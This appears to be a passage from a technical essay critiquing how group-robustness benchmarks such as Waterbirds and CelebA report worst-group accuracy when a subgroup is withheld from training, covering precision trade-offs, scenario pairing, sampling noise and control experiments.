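On CelebA, group DRO raised WGA by 26 points and lowered precision by 15. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between WGA and precision across the models they plotted, and they call the trade-off fundamental. They found a similar trade-off between WGA and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On CelebA, the calibration error was 3.3% for ERM and 8.0% for group DRO.

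Both measures rose together on Waterbirds, so "fundamental" is too strong a word for the precision result. A method that only makes the classifier more likely to predict "blond" will identify more blond men but also produce more false positives, while a method that separates the classes better can identify more blond men with fewer false positives. The trade-off is severe on CelebA because 17,302 of its test photographs show people who are not blond. Misclassifying another 1% of them as blond adds 173 false positives, almost as many as there are blond men in the test set.

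Mahajan and colleagues don't report precision, but it can be estimated fairly closely for CelebA without blond men. CRM made about 1,730 errors. It classified at least 88% of each group correctly, so it missed at most 319 of the 2,660 blond people, and at least 1,411 of its errors were false positives. Its precision for "blond" was therefore 61% or 62%, give or take a few points for rounding. ERM made about 800 errors, about 130 of them on blond men, so its precision was at least about 79%.

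Which classifier is better depends on the use. If a moderation system removes comments automatically, low precision for "toxic" means it removes many harmless ones. If people review every flagged comment, the same precision wastes some of their time but may be acceptable. In medical diagnosis, Yang and colleagues' example, false alarms can lead to unnecessary treatment.

A fall in WGA can likewise exaggerate the damage to a group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a model's decisions after training. The method lowered WGA by 13.3 points, but the loss was only 3.2 points when each group was scored by the mean of its true-positive and true-negative rates. Most of the drop in WGA came from a change in the balance between false positives and false negatives. Both rates can be calculated within each group in that study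 because the groups contain both labels. A group such as "blond men" has only one label, so the equivalent step is to look at blond and non-blond men together.

### Each method's own worst scenario

Mahajan and colleagues compare methods, including the two logit-adjustment methods LC and sLA, by both their mean and their lowest worst-group accuracy (WGA) across scenarios. They find the lowest WGA separately for each method, so the values they compare often come from different scenarios. This affects the comparison on Waterbirds.

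| Withheld group | LC | sLA | CRM | CRM minus sLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (0,0) | 82.0% | 82.3% | 83.0% | +0.7 |
| Landbirds on water (0,1) | 72.0% | 78.7% | 73.0% | −5.7 |
| Waterbirds on land (1,0) | 79.0% | 79.3% | 83.7% | +4.4 |
| Waterbirds on water (1,1) | 69.0% | 69.0% | 75.0% | +6.0 |
| Mean WGA | 75.5% | 77.3% | 78.7% | +1.4 |
| Lowest WGA | 69.0% | 69.0% | 73.0% | +4.0 |

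CRM leads sLA by 1.4 points on the mean and by 4.0 on the lowest figure. But sLA's lowest figure comes from the scenario without waterbirds on water, and CRM's from the one without landbirds on water. In CRM's worst scenario, sLA is ahead by 5.7 points, so the four-point lead does not mean that CRM copes better when its hardest group is missing.

Mahajan and colleagues make a slip of this kind in their discussion. They report LC at 69.0% and CRM at 73.0% "for the worst case scenario of dropping the group (0,1)", but their results table lists LC at 72.0% in that scenario and at 69.0% when (1,1) is dropped. CRM's lead over LC when (0,1) is dropped is therefore one point, not four.

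There is a general rule behind these numbers. Suppose that method M has its worst scenario at z and method M′ has its worst at z′. Then

W(M, z) − W(M′, z) ≤ L(M) − L(M′) ≤ W(M, z′) − W(M′, z′).

The left inequality holds because M′ scores at least L(M′) in scenario z, and the right one because M scores at least L(M) in scenario z′. The gap between the two lowest figures therefore lies between the gap in M's worst scenario and the gap in M′'s worst scenario. For CRM and sLA on Waterbirds, those limits are −5.7 and +6.0, so either method could have the higher worst-scenario score.

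On CelebA, CRM's lowest WGA is 73.3%, when blond women are missing from training, and group DRO's is 51.7%, when blond men are missing. The 21.6-point difference therefore compares results with different groups missing. When the same group is missing for both methods, CRM leads by 1.6 points if that group is blond women and by 36.3 points if it is blond men.

CRM and sLA differ most on CivilComments. CRM's lowest WGA is 5 points higher than sLA's (60.0% against 55.0%), but the two minimums come from different scenarios. sLA scores 70.0% in the scenario where CRM scores 60.0%, and CRM scores 68.0% in the one where sLA scores 55.0%.

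On MultiNLI, both methods do worst when training omits neutral sentence pairs that have no negation word. Worst-group accuracy in that scenario is 31.0% for CRM and 19.7% for sLA, and both misclassify most of their worst group. Their means across scenarios are much closer, at 58.7% and 55.0%, so reporting only the mean would hide most of CRM's advantage in the hardest scenario.

### How the methods rank

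The next table gives the mean WGA and lowest WGA for each of the eight methods. It omits NICO++ because that dataset has only one scenario. CRM also had the highest WGA in that scenario.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0 / 28.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 60.5 / 48.3 | 7.5 / 0.0 | 55.9 / 36.3 |
| IRM | 28.7 / 0.3 | 40.1 / 28.7 | 55.8 / 44.7 | 8.1 / 0.0 | 53.5 / 28.3 |
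| VREx | 45.6 / 22.7 | 49.2 / 30.3 | 59.9 / 48.3 | 4.1 / 0.0 | 57.5 / 30.7 |
| Mixup | 52.2 / 19.7 | 42.8 / 17.3 | 62.8 / 52.3 | 14.6 / 0.0 | 55.4 / 33.7 |
| Group DRO | 42.3 / 11.7 | 67.8 / 51.7 | 63.8 / 52.7 | 34.3 / 0.0 | 61.6 / 43.7 |
| LC | 75.5 / 69.0 | 57.4 / 21.0 | 68.2 / 62.0 | 54.3 / 20.0 | 65.7 / 53.7 |
| sLA | 77.3 / 69.0 | 57.4 / 21.3 | 63.0 / 46.7 | 55.0 / 19.7 | 65.6 / 55.0 |
| CRM | 78.7 / 73.0 | 81.8 / 73.3 | 73.4 / 70.0 | 58.7 / 31.0 | 67.9 / 60.0 |

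CRM comes first on every dataset by either summary, but it isn't the best method for every missing group. It had the highest WGA in 20 of the 34 scenarios behind this table. In the other 14, at least one other method did better, and sometimes it was a simple one. For example, when indoor cats were missing from MetaShift's training data, ERM scored 80.3% and CRM 73.3%. CRM's main strength is that its WGA never fell below 50% outside MultiNLI, while every other method's did at least once.

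The ranking below first place depends on whether methods are compared by their mean or their minimum. On CelebA, LC and sLA have a higher mean than VREx (57.4% against 49.2%) but a lower minimum (about 21% against 30.3%), because they do very badly when blond women are withheld from training. On Waterbirds, group DRO and ERM have nearly the same mean, but group DRO's minimum is less than half of ERM's.

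CRM's lead in mean WGA over the next-best method is 28.9 points on the 32-group version of CelebA, compared with 14.0 on the four-group version. On the 32-group version, CRM scored 63.2%, LC 34.3%, group DRO 11.2% and ERM 0.9%. CRM's average accuracy there was 91.0%, which was below ERM's 94.8% and higher than only IRM's and VREx's.

### A guarantee or a paired comparison

The case for using each method's own worst scenario is that it gives a lower bound on accuracy across the scenarios. CRM's lowest WGA on CelebA is 73.3%, so whichever of the four groups was missing, CRM got at least that share of every test group right. For Group DRO, the figure is only 51.7%. Someone who doesn't know which group will be missing and wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose the method with the highest such figure, even though the two figures come from different scenarios.

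But few people are in that position. Group DRO, sLA and CRM all use attribute labels in training, and a developer who has those labels can count the groups and find the empty one. If the empty group is landbirds on water, the developer can compare the figures for that case, 78.7% for sLA and 73.0% for CRM, and doesn't need the guarantee. The guarantee matters more to someone choosing a default method for many future datasets.

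Comparing two methods within one scenario also means that both have the same training examples and the same missing group, so the difference between them can't come from one having an easier scenario. The mean WGA keeps this pairing, since the difference between two means is the mean of the differences within scenarios. The minimum WGA doesn't keep it, because the two methods' minima can come from different scenarios.

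The mean also has a weakness, because it treats every group as equally likely to be missing, when in practice a small group is more likely to be absent than a large one. A bird collection, for example, is much more likely to lack waterbirds on land than landbirds on land. Weighting the scenarios by plausibility would put most of the weight on waterbirds on land, where CRM leads sLA by 4.4 points, and on blond men in CelebA, where it leads by 33.3 points.

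The guarantee from worst-group accuracy holds only when the test examples within each group resemble those in the benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the examples within the smallest group, for instance by altering the mix of bird species. One method, PDE, had performed slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after such a change.

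### What to print

The best thing to publish is the full table of acc(M, z, g), with one row per withheld group and one column per test group, because a reader can calculate every summary from it. The table has 16 numbers per method for a dataset with four groups, which fits in an appendix, and 256 for CivilComments, which belongs in a downloadable file. Mahajan and colleagues print average accuracy, group-balanced accuracy and WGA for each scenario, but not the accuracy for each group, so a reader can't confirm that the worst group is the withheld one.

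The worst group often differs from one model to the next. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, it changed in more than half of the comparisons between ERM models trained with different random seeds. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports a similar result for coverage, the share of examples for which a model's set of candidate labels includes the right one. With a separate threshold for each group, the group that most often had the lowest coverage was the worst in only 30–41% of evaluations, compared with 25% if all four groups were equally likely to be worst. For this reason, the paper reports only the lowest coverage and not which group had it. In a benchmark that withholds a group from training, though, knowing which group is worst is informative, so it is worth reporting alongside the minimum.

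A full table also lets readers find errors. Mahajan and colleagues give ERM a mean WGA of 7.5% on MultiNLI, but the six scenario figures they print average 8.7%. A run that failed to learn anything could explain the difference if they counted it in the mean but not in the scenario table. It would also explain why ERM's average accuracy on MultiNLI has a standard error of 2.1 points, when no other method's exceeds 0.3.

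Beside the table, a paper should report all four summaries and name the scenario that produced each lowest WGA. If it claims that one method beats another, it should also give the difference within each scenario. It should report precision for each class. It should also state the group proportions that a method assumes at test time, because CRM's scores changed a lot when those proportions changed.

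Group-balanced accuracy is a useful addition to WGA because no single group determines it. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses it as the main measure of robustness, partly because it changes smoothly as the group accuracies change, and reports that it rises with WGA. But it can't replace WGA. On CivilComments, CRM had the highest mean WGA of the eight methods, but its group-balanced accuracy of 78.4% was the same as ERM's and slightly below sLA's 79.1%.

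## What can cause a low worst-group score

When training on Waterbirds leaves out waterbirds on water, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 38.7%. The published averages imply that ERM did about equally badly on waterbirds on land, which were in the training data. Only 56 of the 3,738 remaining training images show waterbirds, so the model probably had trouble with waterbirds on any background, not only with the combination it never saw.

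Deleting a group from training removes a combination of label and attribute, but it also changes the class balance, the correlation between label and attribute, and the amount of training data. The score is noisy when the worst test group is small.

### Which group is worst

Mahajan and colleagues don't print the accuracy of each group, but on Waterbirds a reader can recover some of it from the averages. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generative methods against spurious correlations, gives the test set's composition: 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Landbirds therefore make up 77.8% of the test set, and

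- average accuracy = 0.778 × (mean of the two landbird groups) + 0.222 × (mean of the two waterbird groups)
- group-balanced accuracy = 0.5 × (mean of the two landbird groups) + 0.5 × (mean of the two waterbird groups)

Solving these two equations for ERM gives the last two columns below. Rounding in the published figures could shift these values by a point or two.

| Withheld group | Worst-group accuracy | Mean of the landbird groups | Mean of the waterbird groups |
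|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 67.0% | 67% | 97% |
| Landbirds on water | 28.0% | 64% | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3% | 89% | 67% |
| Waterbirds on water | 38.7% | 100% | 39% |

In the second row, one landbird group scored 28%, so the other must have scored nearly 100%. A gap like this is expected when a model fails on a missing combination, and the third row has the same pattern for waterbirds. In the first and last rows, the mean of the two groups is about the same as the minimum, so ERM did about equally badly on both. The deletion had left one class very rare, and ERM rarely predicted it on either background. LC and sLA, the two logit-adjustment methods, scored 69.0% in the last scenario, and the same calculation gives about 70% for both of their waterbird groups. They therefore gained 30 points over ERM on both the missing combination and the one included in training.

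Two methods can also have similar scores in one scenario and fail on different groups. Without non-blond men in CelebA, the worst-group accuracy was 72.7% for group DRO and 71.0% for LC. If a group makes up a share s of the test set and has the lowest accuracy, W, then average accuracy can't exceed

1 − s(1 − W),

which is the figure for a classifier that gets everyone else right. Non-blond men are 37.7% of the test set. If they were LC's worst group, its average accuracy could be at most 89.1%, but it was 93.0%. Non-blond women are an even larger group, so the same argument rules them out. LC's worst group was therefore blond women or blond men, and training included both.

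Group DRO's average accuracy was 85.0% and its group-balanced accuracy was 88.7%. These figures are possible together only if its worst group was a non-blond one, almost certainly the non-blond men withheld from training. So LC missed too many blond people, while group DRO classified too many non-blond men as blond.

Experimenters can show which group caused a low score by reporting both the accuracy on the withheld group and the lowest accuracy among the groups included in training for each scenario. It also helps to report the withheld group's accuracy when training includes every group, because that group may have been hard from the start. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) notes that the smallest group included in training is generally ERM's worst group in the test.

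Research on recognizing new attribute–object combinations already separates the two kinds of accuracy. *FlowComposer* (2026), for example, has separate "Seen" and "Unseen" columns in its results. *Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (2026) uses two test sets, one for familiar combinations and one for new ones, and reports the relative drop between them:

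1 − (average precision on unseen combinations) / (average precision on seen combinations).

The drop between the two test sets can mislead on its own, because it is also small for a method that does badly on both. The choice of training combinations matters too. In the paper's building dataset, training keeps only four pairs of roof type and building use, such as hipped roofs on residential buildings and flat roofs on industrial ones. No two of these pairs share a roof type or a use, so every other pair lies outside the discrete affine hull, and a low score on unseen pairs may be due to the split as much as the method.

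*Representation Matters* (2021) shows results for every pairing of withheld and tested group. For skin images pooled from several medical studies, its grid has one row for each study withheld from training and one column for each study used for evaluation. Performance on a study fell when training omitted that study, and the other columns in the same row show how the omission affected performance on the other studies.

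*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses only the minority group as the test target, which is waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and blond men in CelebA. The score therefore clearly describes that group. But unsupervised domain adaptation normally lets a method train on unlabelled examples from the target, so its results aren't comparable with those of a method trained without them.

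### When deletion weakens the correlation

Deleting the non-blond men from CelebA's training set raises ERM's worst-group accuracy from 52.0% to 86.7%. With nothing deleted, the worst group must be the blond men, because ERM made only about 860 errors on the whole test set, and 52.0% accuracy on the 2,480 blond women, the next-smallest group, would mean about 1,190. The deletion therefore raised accuracy on blond men by at least 34.7 points, even though it added no photographs of them.

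The group counts explain most of the low worst-group score. The table compares the full training set with two versions that each lack one of the large non-blond groups.

| | All groups | Without non-blond men | Without non-blond women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond share of all photographs | 14.9% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Blond share among women | 24.2% | 24.2% | 100% |
| Blond share among men | 2.0% | 100% | 2.0% |
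| Men's share of all photographs | 41.9% | 1.4% | 74.9% |
| Loss saved by knowing gender | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.505 |
| ERM's worst-group accuracy | 52.0% | 86.7% | 37.7% |

The "loss saved" row measures how much a classifier gains by using gender. Suppose that a classifier can't see the hair and has to state a probability of "blond" for each photograph. Its lowest possible average loss is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

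where p is the blond share and log is the natural logarithm. If it also knows the gender, it can use a separate share for women and men, and its lowest loss is the average of H over the two genders, weighted by their sizes. The row gives the difference between the two losses.

In the full data, men's odds of being blond are about one fifteenth of women's, so using gender helps a model trained with ERM predict hair color. The deletion cuts this benefit by about two thirds, and using gender no longer pushes the model toward classifying blond men as not blond.

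The last column makes it less likely that the larger share of blond people explains the gain. Withholding the non-blond women raises that share slightly more, but it also makes gender almost nine times as useful as in the full data, and ERM's score falls.

The same deletion lowers worst-group accuracy for every method that uses attribute labels in training. Without the non-blond men, the score fell from 91.0% to 72.7% for group DRO, 90.0% to 71.0% for LC, 89.0% to 55.7% for VREx, and 89.0% to 85.0% for CRM. These methods had already corrected for most of the correlation, so removing it could help them little. Group DRO may even strengthen the new correlation. If it weights the three remaining groups equally, blond men account for a third of the total weight rather than 1.4%, and every man in the training data is blond. ERM therefore scores 14 points higher than group DRO in this scenario,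 although it scores 39 points lower when the training data includes every group.

Similarly, ERM's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift rises from 63.0% to 80.3% when training omits indoor cats, probably because indoor cats are the main reason an indoor setting predicts "cat". All the indoor animals left in training are dogs, yet ERM classifies at least 80.3% of the indoor cats in the test set correctly. Checking whether the CelebA explanation also applies here would require the four group counts, but Mahajan and colleagues give only the dataset's total size.

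In a milder example from Waterbirds, withholding landbirds on land raises ERM's score from 62.3% to 67.0%. In 11 of the 34 scenarios across the five datasets that have more than one, ERM scored higher than it did with nothing deleted. Seven of these are in CivilComments, where the gains are at most 4.3 points and could be noise, since the score with nothing deleted has a standard error of 2.5 points.

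### How much data goes missing

The withheld groups also differ in size. Withholding landbirds on land removes 73% of the Waterbirds training images, while withholding waterbirds on land removes 1.2%. Most methods lose more accuracy when the smaller group is withheld.

| Method | Nothing deleted | Without 3,498 landbirds on land | Without 56 waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.3% | 67.0% | 38.3% |
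| Group DRO | 87.3% | 59.7% | 67.0% |
| LC | 88.7% | 82.0% | 79.0% |
| sLA | 89.7% | 82.3% | 79.3% |
| CRM | 86.0% | 83.0% | 83.7% |

Group DRO's 20-point loss in the last column comes from which 56 images were removed, not from having less data in general. If an experimenter deleted 56 images at random, on average fewer than one would show a waterbird on land. When group DRO gives all four groups equal weight, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, so the few images of waterbirds on land have a large influence on the model.

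The larger deletion could lower scores a good deal just by reducing the amount of training data. An experimenter could check this by deleting the same number of images at random, training every method on the rest, and repeating this with several random draws. If a method's score drops as much in this control as it does when the combination is withheld, the missing combination isn't needed to explain the drop.

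One drawback of purely random deletion is that it also shrinks the groups that were already small. A second control would delete the 3,498 images at random from the landbirds only. The table shows the expected training sets.

| Training images | Scenario | Random deletion | Random deletion of landbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0 | 946 | 175 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 50 | 9 |
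| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 15 | 56 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 286 | 1,057 |
| Total | 1,297 | 1,297 | 1,297 |

The landbird control has the same number of images and the same share of waterbirds as the scenario, so any difference in score comes from the backgrounds of the 184 remaining landbirds. Comparing the two would directly test the earlier suggestion that ERM's 67.0% reflects a shortage of landbirds. If the shortage is the cause, ERM's mean accuracy on the two landbird groups should be about as low in the control.

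Mahajan and colleagues report neither control, and nobody else seems to have published one for these benchmarks. This may be because each control would require as many training runs as the scenario it checks, multiplied by the number of random draws.

Some related work suggests that the amount of data withheld is a poor guide to the effect of withholding it. In *Representation Matters*, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and withholding them raised the area under the ROC curve on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. This measure is 1 when every positive case is ranked above every negative case and 0.5 for a random ranking. The paper notes that changes in the mix of labels may explain some of the effects of withholding a study.

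*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* calculated the best possible linear classifier for 49³ mixes of four groups, with normally distributed features. The balanced mix gave a group-balanced accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 0.918, so many uneven mixes were nearly as good as the balanced one. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) found in experiments that a subgroup's share of the training data is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others. The paper attributes this to how well the model's internal representation separates the subgroups. If that is right, two deletions of equal size could have very different effects, and experimenters would need a control for each scenario.

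### The comparison with undeleted data

Mahajan and colleagues also train each method on the original data and call the resulting worst-group accuracy its "oracle" performance. They treat the drop from that score when groups are deleted as a sign of sensitivity to missing groups. The table gives the oracle score, then the mean over the deletion scenarios.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
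|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.3 → 43.0 | 52.0 → 39.0 | 63.0 → 60.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.3 → 42.3 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 80.7 → 63.8 |
| LC | 88.7 → 75.5 | 90.0 → 57.4 | 80.0 → 68.2 |
| sLA | 89.7 → 77.3 | 86.7 → 57.4 | 80.0 → 63.0 |
| CRM | 86.0 → 78.7 | 89.0 → 81.8 | 74.7 → 73.4 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 87.3% with every group present in training, but averages 42.3% when one is withheld. The method can do well on this dataset, so the 45-point fall must come from withholding a group. CRM loses only 7.3 points when a group is withheld, and then scores far higher than group DRO.

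The size of the fall is a bad way to rank methods because it depends on where each method starts. ERM loses 19.3 points on Waterbirds, less than half as much as group DRO, but the two end within a point of each other. On MetaShift, ERM loses 2.5 points and sLA loses 17.0, but sLA ends higher. CRM's fall of 1.3 points there looks impressive partly because CRM started about five points below LC and sLA.

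The undeleted score is not an upper limit, although the name "oracle" suggests one. On CelebA without the non-blond men, ERM scores 86.7%, which is 34.7 points above its oracle. This scenario shrinks ERM's average gap in the table to 13.0 points. In the other three scenarios, ERM averages 23.1%, which is 28.9 points below the undeleted score.

The score with no group deleted also depends heavily on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues used a larger hyperparameter search and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy. With every group present, their ERM models scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, which is 23.2 and 27.7 points above the "oracle" scores. Both gaps are larger than ERM's average loss from the deletions. On the two text datasets that both papers used, the papers' scores with every group present differ by at most half a point, so this sensitivity to tuning may be confined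 to images.

The run that keeps the group has it in both its training and validation data. The fall in accuracy when the group is withheld therefore combines the loss of training examples with the loss of validation examples used to choose settings. An experimenter could separate the two effects by training on the full training set but choosing settings on validation data that excludes the group.

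### Noise in a small test group

CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men. If a classifier's true accuracy on such photographs is p and the test contains n of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

The standard error of accuracy on the 180 blond men is 3.7 points at an accuracy of 50%, 3.3 points at ERM's 27.7% and 2.4 points at CRM's 88.0%. For the 9,767 non-blond women it is at most 0.5 points. A difference of two or three points between methods on blond men could easily disappear with a different sample of 180 photographs.

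The standard errors that Mahajan and colleagues print measure the variation between three training runs on the same test photographs. For CRM trained without blond men, that error is 0.6 points. Averaging over more runs would reduce it, but not the uncertainty from having only 180 test photographs. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than single scores, because all methods are tested on the same photographs and an unusually hard set lowers all their scores.

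The standard error formula fails when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a classifier gets none of 180 photographs right, the standard error comes out as zero, although the true accuracy could plausibly be as high as 1.7%. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that standard errors of this kind can be too small for small groups with extreme proportions, and proposes a Bayesian test instead.

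Wrong labels in the test set also affect small groups the most. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) notes that some CelebA labels are incorrect. If annotators had marked 0.5% of the non-blond men in the test set as blond, about 38 of the 180 photographs labeled "blond men" would be wrong, and a perfect classifier would score only about 79% on the group. The true error rate is unknown, but someone could check all 180 photographs by eye in an hour.

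### Why the minimum comes out too low

Even if each group's measured accuracy is right on average, the lowest of them is too low on average. The smaller of two measurements is their mean minus half the distance between them. If two groups both have true accuracy μ, and their measured accuracies vary independently and normally with standard error σ, that distance averages 2σ/√π. The expected minimum is therefore μ − σ/√π, or about 0.56σ below the true accuracy.

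For k equal groups the expected minimum is μ − cσ, where

c = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(k−1) dz,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* gives this formula and the value 1.03 for four groups. The same formula gives about 1.77 for 16 groups and 2.07 for 32. If a classifier had a true accuracy of 90% on every group and each group had 180 test photographs, σ would be 2.2 points. The expected worst-group accuracy would be 87.7% with four groups and 86.0% with 16.

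The bias nearly vanishes if one group is much harder than the others. When ERM trains on all of CelebA, the model's accuracy is 52% on blond men and averages about 95% on the other three groups, so another group will almost never score lowest by chance. The bias is largest when accuracy is about equal across groups. Robust training methods aim for this, so the bias lowers the scores of successful methods the most.

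Sampling noise has only a modest effect on CRM's worst-group score on CelebA without blond men, because three of the four test groups are large. CRM's group-balanced accuracy was 91.0% and its worst-group accuracy was 88.0%. If its true accuracy were 91% on every group, noise alone would lower the expected worst-group score to about 90%, which would explain roughly one point of the three-point gap.

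*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* makes this kind of check by simulation. It sets a separate threshold for each group, so each group's prediction sets should include the right label 90% of the time. On Waterbirds, the lowest of the four measured rates averaged 86.6%. A simulated procedure with the same group sizes and a true rate of exactly 90% in every group gave 87.0%, so nearly all of the apparent shortfall was noise.

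Taking the minimum in each training run before averaging across runs can lower the figure further. Each run's minimum is no higher than any group's accuracy in that run, so the mean of the minima is no higher than the lowest group mean. For example, if groups A and B score 60% and 80% in one run and 80% and 60% in the next, the mean of the minima is 60%, but both groups have a mean of 70%. The mean of the minima describes how well a typical trained model does on its worst group, which is what matters to someone who will use only one model. The lowest group mean shows whether the method consistently does poorly on a particular group.

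*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) takes the worst group's score in each of 5,000 runs (50 seeds for each of 100 divisions of the data) and then averages these scores. It warns that the result differs from the worst of the printed group means. Because the divisions overlap, the 5,000 scores aren't independent, so the paper applies a correction that widens the intervals. If each test set were a quarter the size of its training set, the corrected standard error would be about five times the one calculated as if the 100 divisions were independent. To compare two methods, the paper subtracts one's score from the other's within each run, then averages the differences.

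### Three runs of the 32-group test

The version of CelebA with 32 groups has the noisiest scores. With no group deleted, sLA's worst-group accuracy has a mean of 26.3% and a standard error of 26.3 points over three runs. These two numbers reveal the individual results. For three runs with scores x₁, x₂ and x₃ and mean m, the squared standard error is

(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − 3m²) / 6.

Setting this equal to m² gives x₁² + x₂² + x₃² = 9m² = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)², which holds only if the products of different scores add up to zero. Accuracies can't be negative, so at least two of the three must be zero. The third is then 3 × 26.3%, or about 79%.

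| Method | Mean (standard error) | Runs that fit |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 (0.0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Group DRO | 0.0 (0.0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mixup | 14.7 (14.7) | 0, 0, 44 |
| VREx | 25.0 (25.0) | 0, 0, 75 |
| sLA | 26.3 (26.3) | 0, 0, 79 |
| LC | 52.0 (26.1) | 0, and two near 78 |
| CRM | 73.7 (2.9) | All well above 0 |

A jump from 0% to 79% between runs of the same method suggests that the worst group is tiny. The 180 blond men in the test set fall into eight combinations of eyeglasses, hats and earrings, and some of these combinations may have only one or two photographs. If a group has a single photograph, misclassifying it makes the model's worst-group accuracy 0%.

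This also undermines the comparison with undeleted data. When the experimenters withheld each of the 32 groups in turn, sLA's mean rose from 26.3% to 33.0% and group DRO's from 0.0% to 11.2%. These increases are weak evidence that missing groups help these methods, because one more good run out of three would have doubled sLA's undeleted score.

CRM's advantage on this test is probably real, because it scored above zero in all three runs with no groups removed and has the highest mean when groups are missing. But the size of its lead may depend on a few photographs. Testing on 32 scenarios doesn't solve this problem, because they all use the same test set, so a single difficult photograph can lower a method's score in all of them.

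Three runs can also miss a failure that happens only occasionally. *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022) describes an earlier experiment on CelebA that withheld one group at a time, with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute, and measured the lowest accuracy over the groups. For three of the four withheld groups, one of the five runs of a method called GEORGE was an extreme outlier. If a method fails in a fifth of its runs, three runs will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The paper's main plots omit the outliers to keep the other results readable, and the full plots are in an appendix. With so few runs, printing every run's score is better than printing a mean and a standard error.

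### Corrections from other fields

A closely related bias occurs in fairness audits of models. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the differences between groups exaggerate those differences, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't fix this. The resulting interval is for a biased estimate, so it can miss the true difference far more often than its stated confidence level implies.

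For one summary, the variance between groups, there is a simple correction. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives it as

corrected variance = max(0, measured variance − mean squared standard error).

Suppose four groups score 87%, 89%, 91% and 93%, each with a standard error of 2.2 points. The measured variance is 6.7 and the mean squared standard error is 4.8. Subtracting the second from the first leaves about 1.8, so most of the apparent spread is noise. The formula helps show whether the groups differ enough for the minimum to be informative, but it doesn't give a corrected minimum.

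Medical statisticians face a similar problem, with a maximum instead of a minimum, when they search a trial for the subgroup that benefits most from a treatment. The largest estimated benefit tends to be too large, which they call the winner's curse. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) handles this with Guo and He's modified bootstrap, which accounts for the search when computing a lower confidence bound on the largest benefit. The worst group has the largest error rate, so the same procedure could give a lower confidence bound on that error rate, and hence an upper bound on worst-group accuracy.

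Such corrections are imperfect. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) finds that its own correction removes most of the winner's curse, but that the remaining bias can be about as large as the standard error. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several published corrections and recommends different ones for different aims, such as low bias, low mean squared error or reliable confidence intervals. A benchmark designer would therefore first have to decide whether to estimate worst-group accuracy or bound it.

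A simpler remedy is to divide the test set in two, find the worst group in one half, and measure its accuracy in the other. The selection doesn't bias the second measurement, although the chosen group may not be the one with the lowest true accuracy. The measurement is also less precise because it uses fewer examples. With 90 blond men instead of 180, the standard error at 50% accuracy rises from 3.7 to 5.3 points. Reducing it to one point would take 2,500 test photographs of blond men, more than CelebA has in its training, validation and test sets combined.

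## Other ways to withhold data, and how to judge a benchmark

Deleting one group at a time also changes the class balance and the amount of training data. Some other designs avoid these changes, and some remove something other than a single combination of label and attribute.

| What the training data lacks | What the test measures | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Whether a method copes with one gap in realistic data | The dataset already exists and has few groups |
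| Many pairings of two properties | How accuracy changes as the gaps multiply | Researchers can choose the properties of each example |
| Combinations of several properties | Whether a model learns each property separately | Examples have three or more annotated properties |
| Everyone with one attribute value | Whether learning transfers to an unfamiliar population | The system will meet a new population |
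| Annotations for some groups | Whether a method helps groups that nobody has listed | The data covers every group but the labels don't |

### Fewer colours for each shape

Tsirigotis and colleagues call their set of robotic-arm photographs sMPI3D. Its six shapes and six colours make 36 pairings. For each shape they pick C colours at random, with C between 2 and 5, so that each colour also goes with C shapes. The training set has 180,000 images of the selected pairings and the validation set 18,000. The test set has 54,000 images spread over all 36 pairings. They repeat this with five random selections for each C, because some selections may be easier than others.

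The training set is the same size at every C, and all shapes and colours are equally common in it. A low score at C = 2 therefore can't come from a smaller training set or a rare class, as it can when an experimenter deletes a group from Waterbirds. But colour predicts shape better as C falls. Knowing the colour lowers a classifier's best possible loss by log(6/C), which is 0.18 at C = 5 and 1.10 at C = 2. In CelebA without blond men, knowing the gender lowers it by only 0.08.

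The group-balanced accuracies in the earlier table mix familiar and new pairings. If s is the accuracy on familiar pairings and u the accuracy on new ones, then

group-balanced accuracy = (C/6) · s + (1 − C/6) · u.

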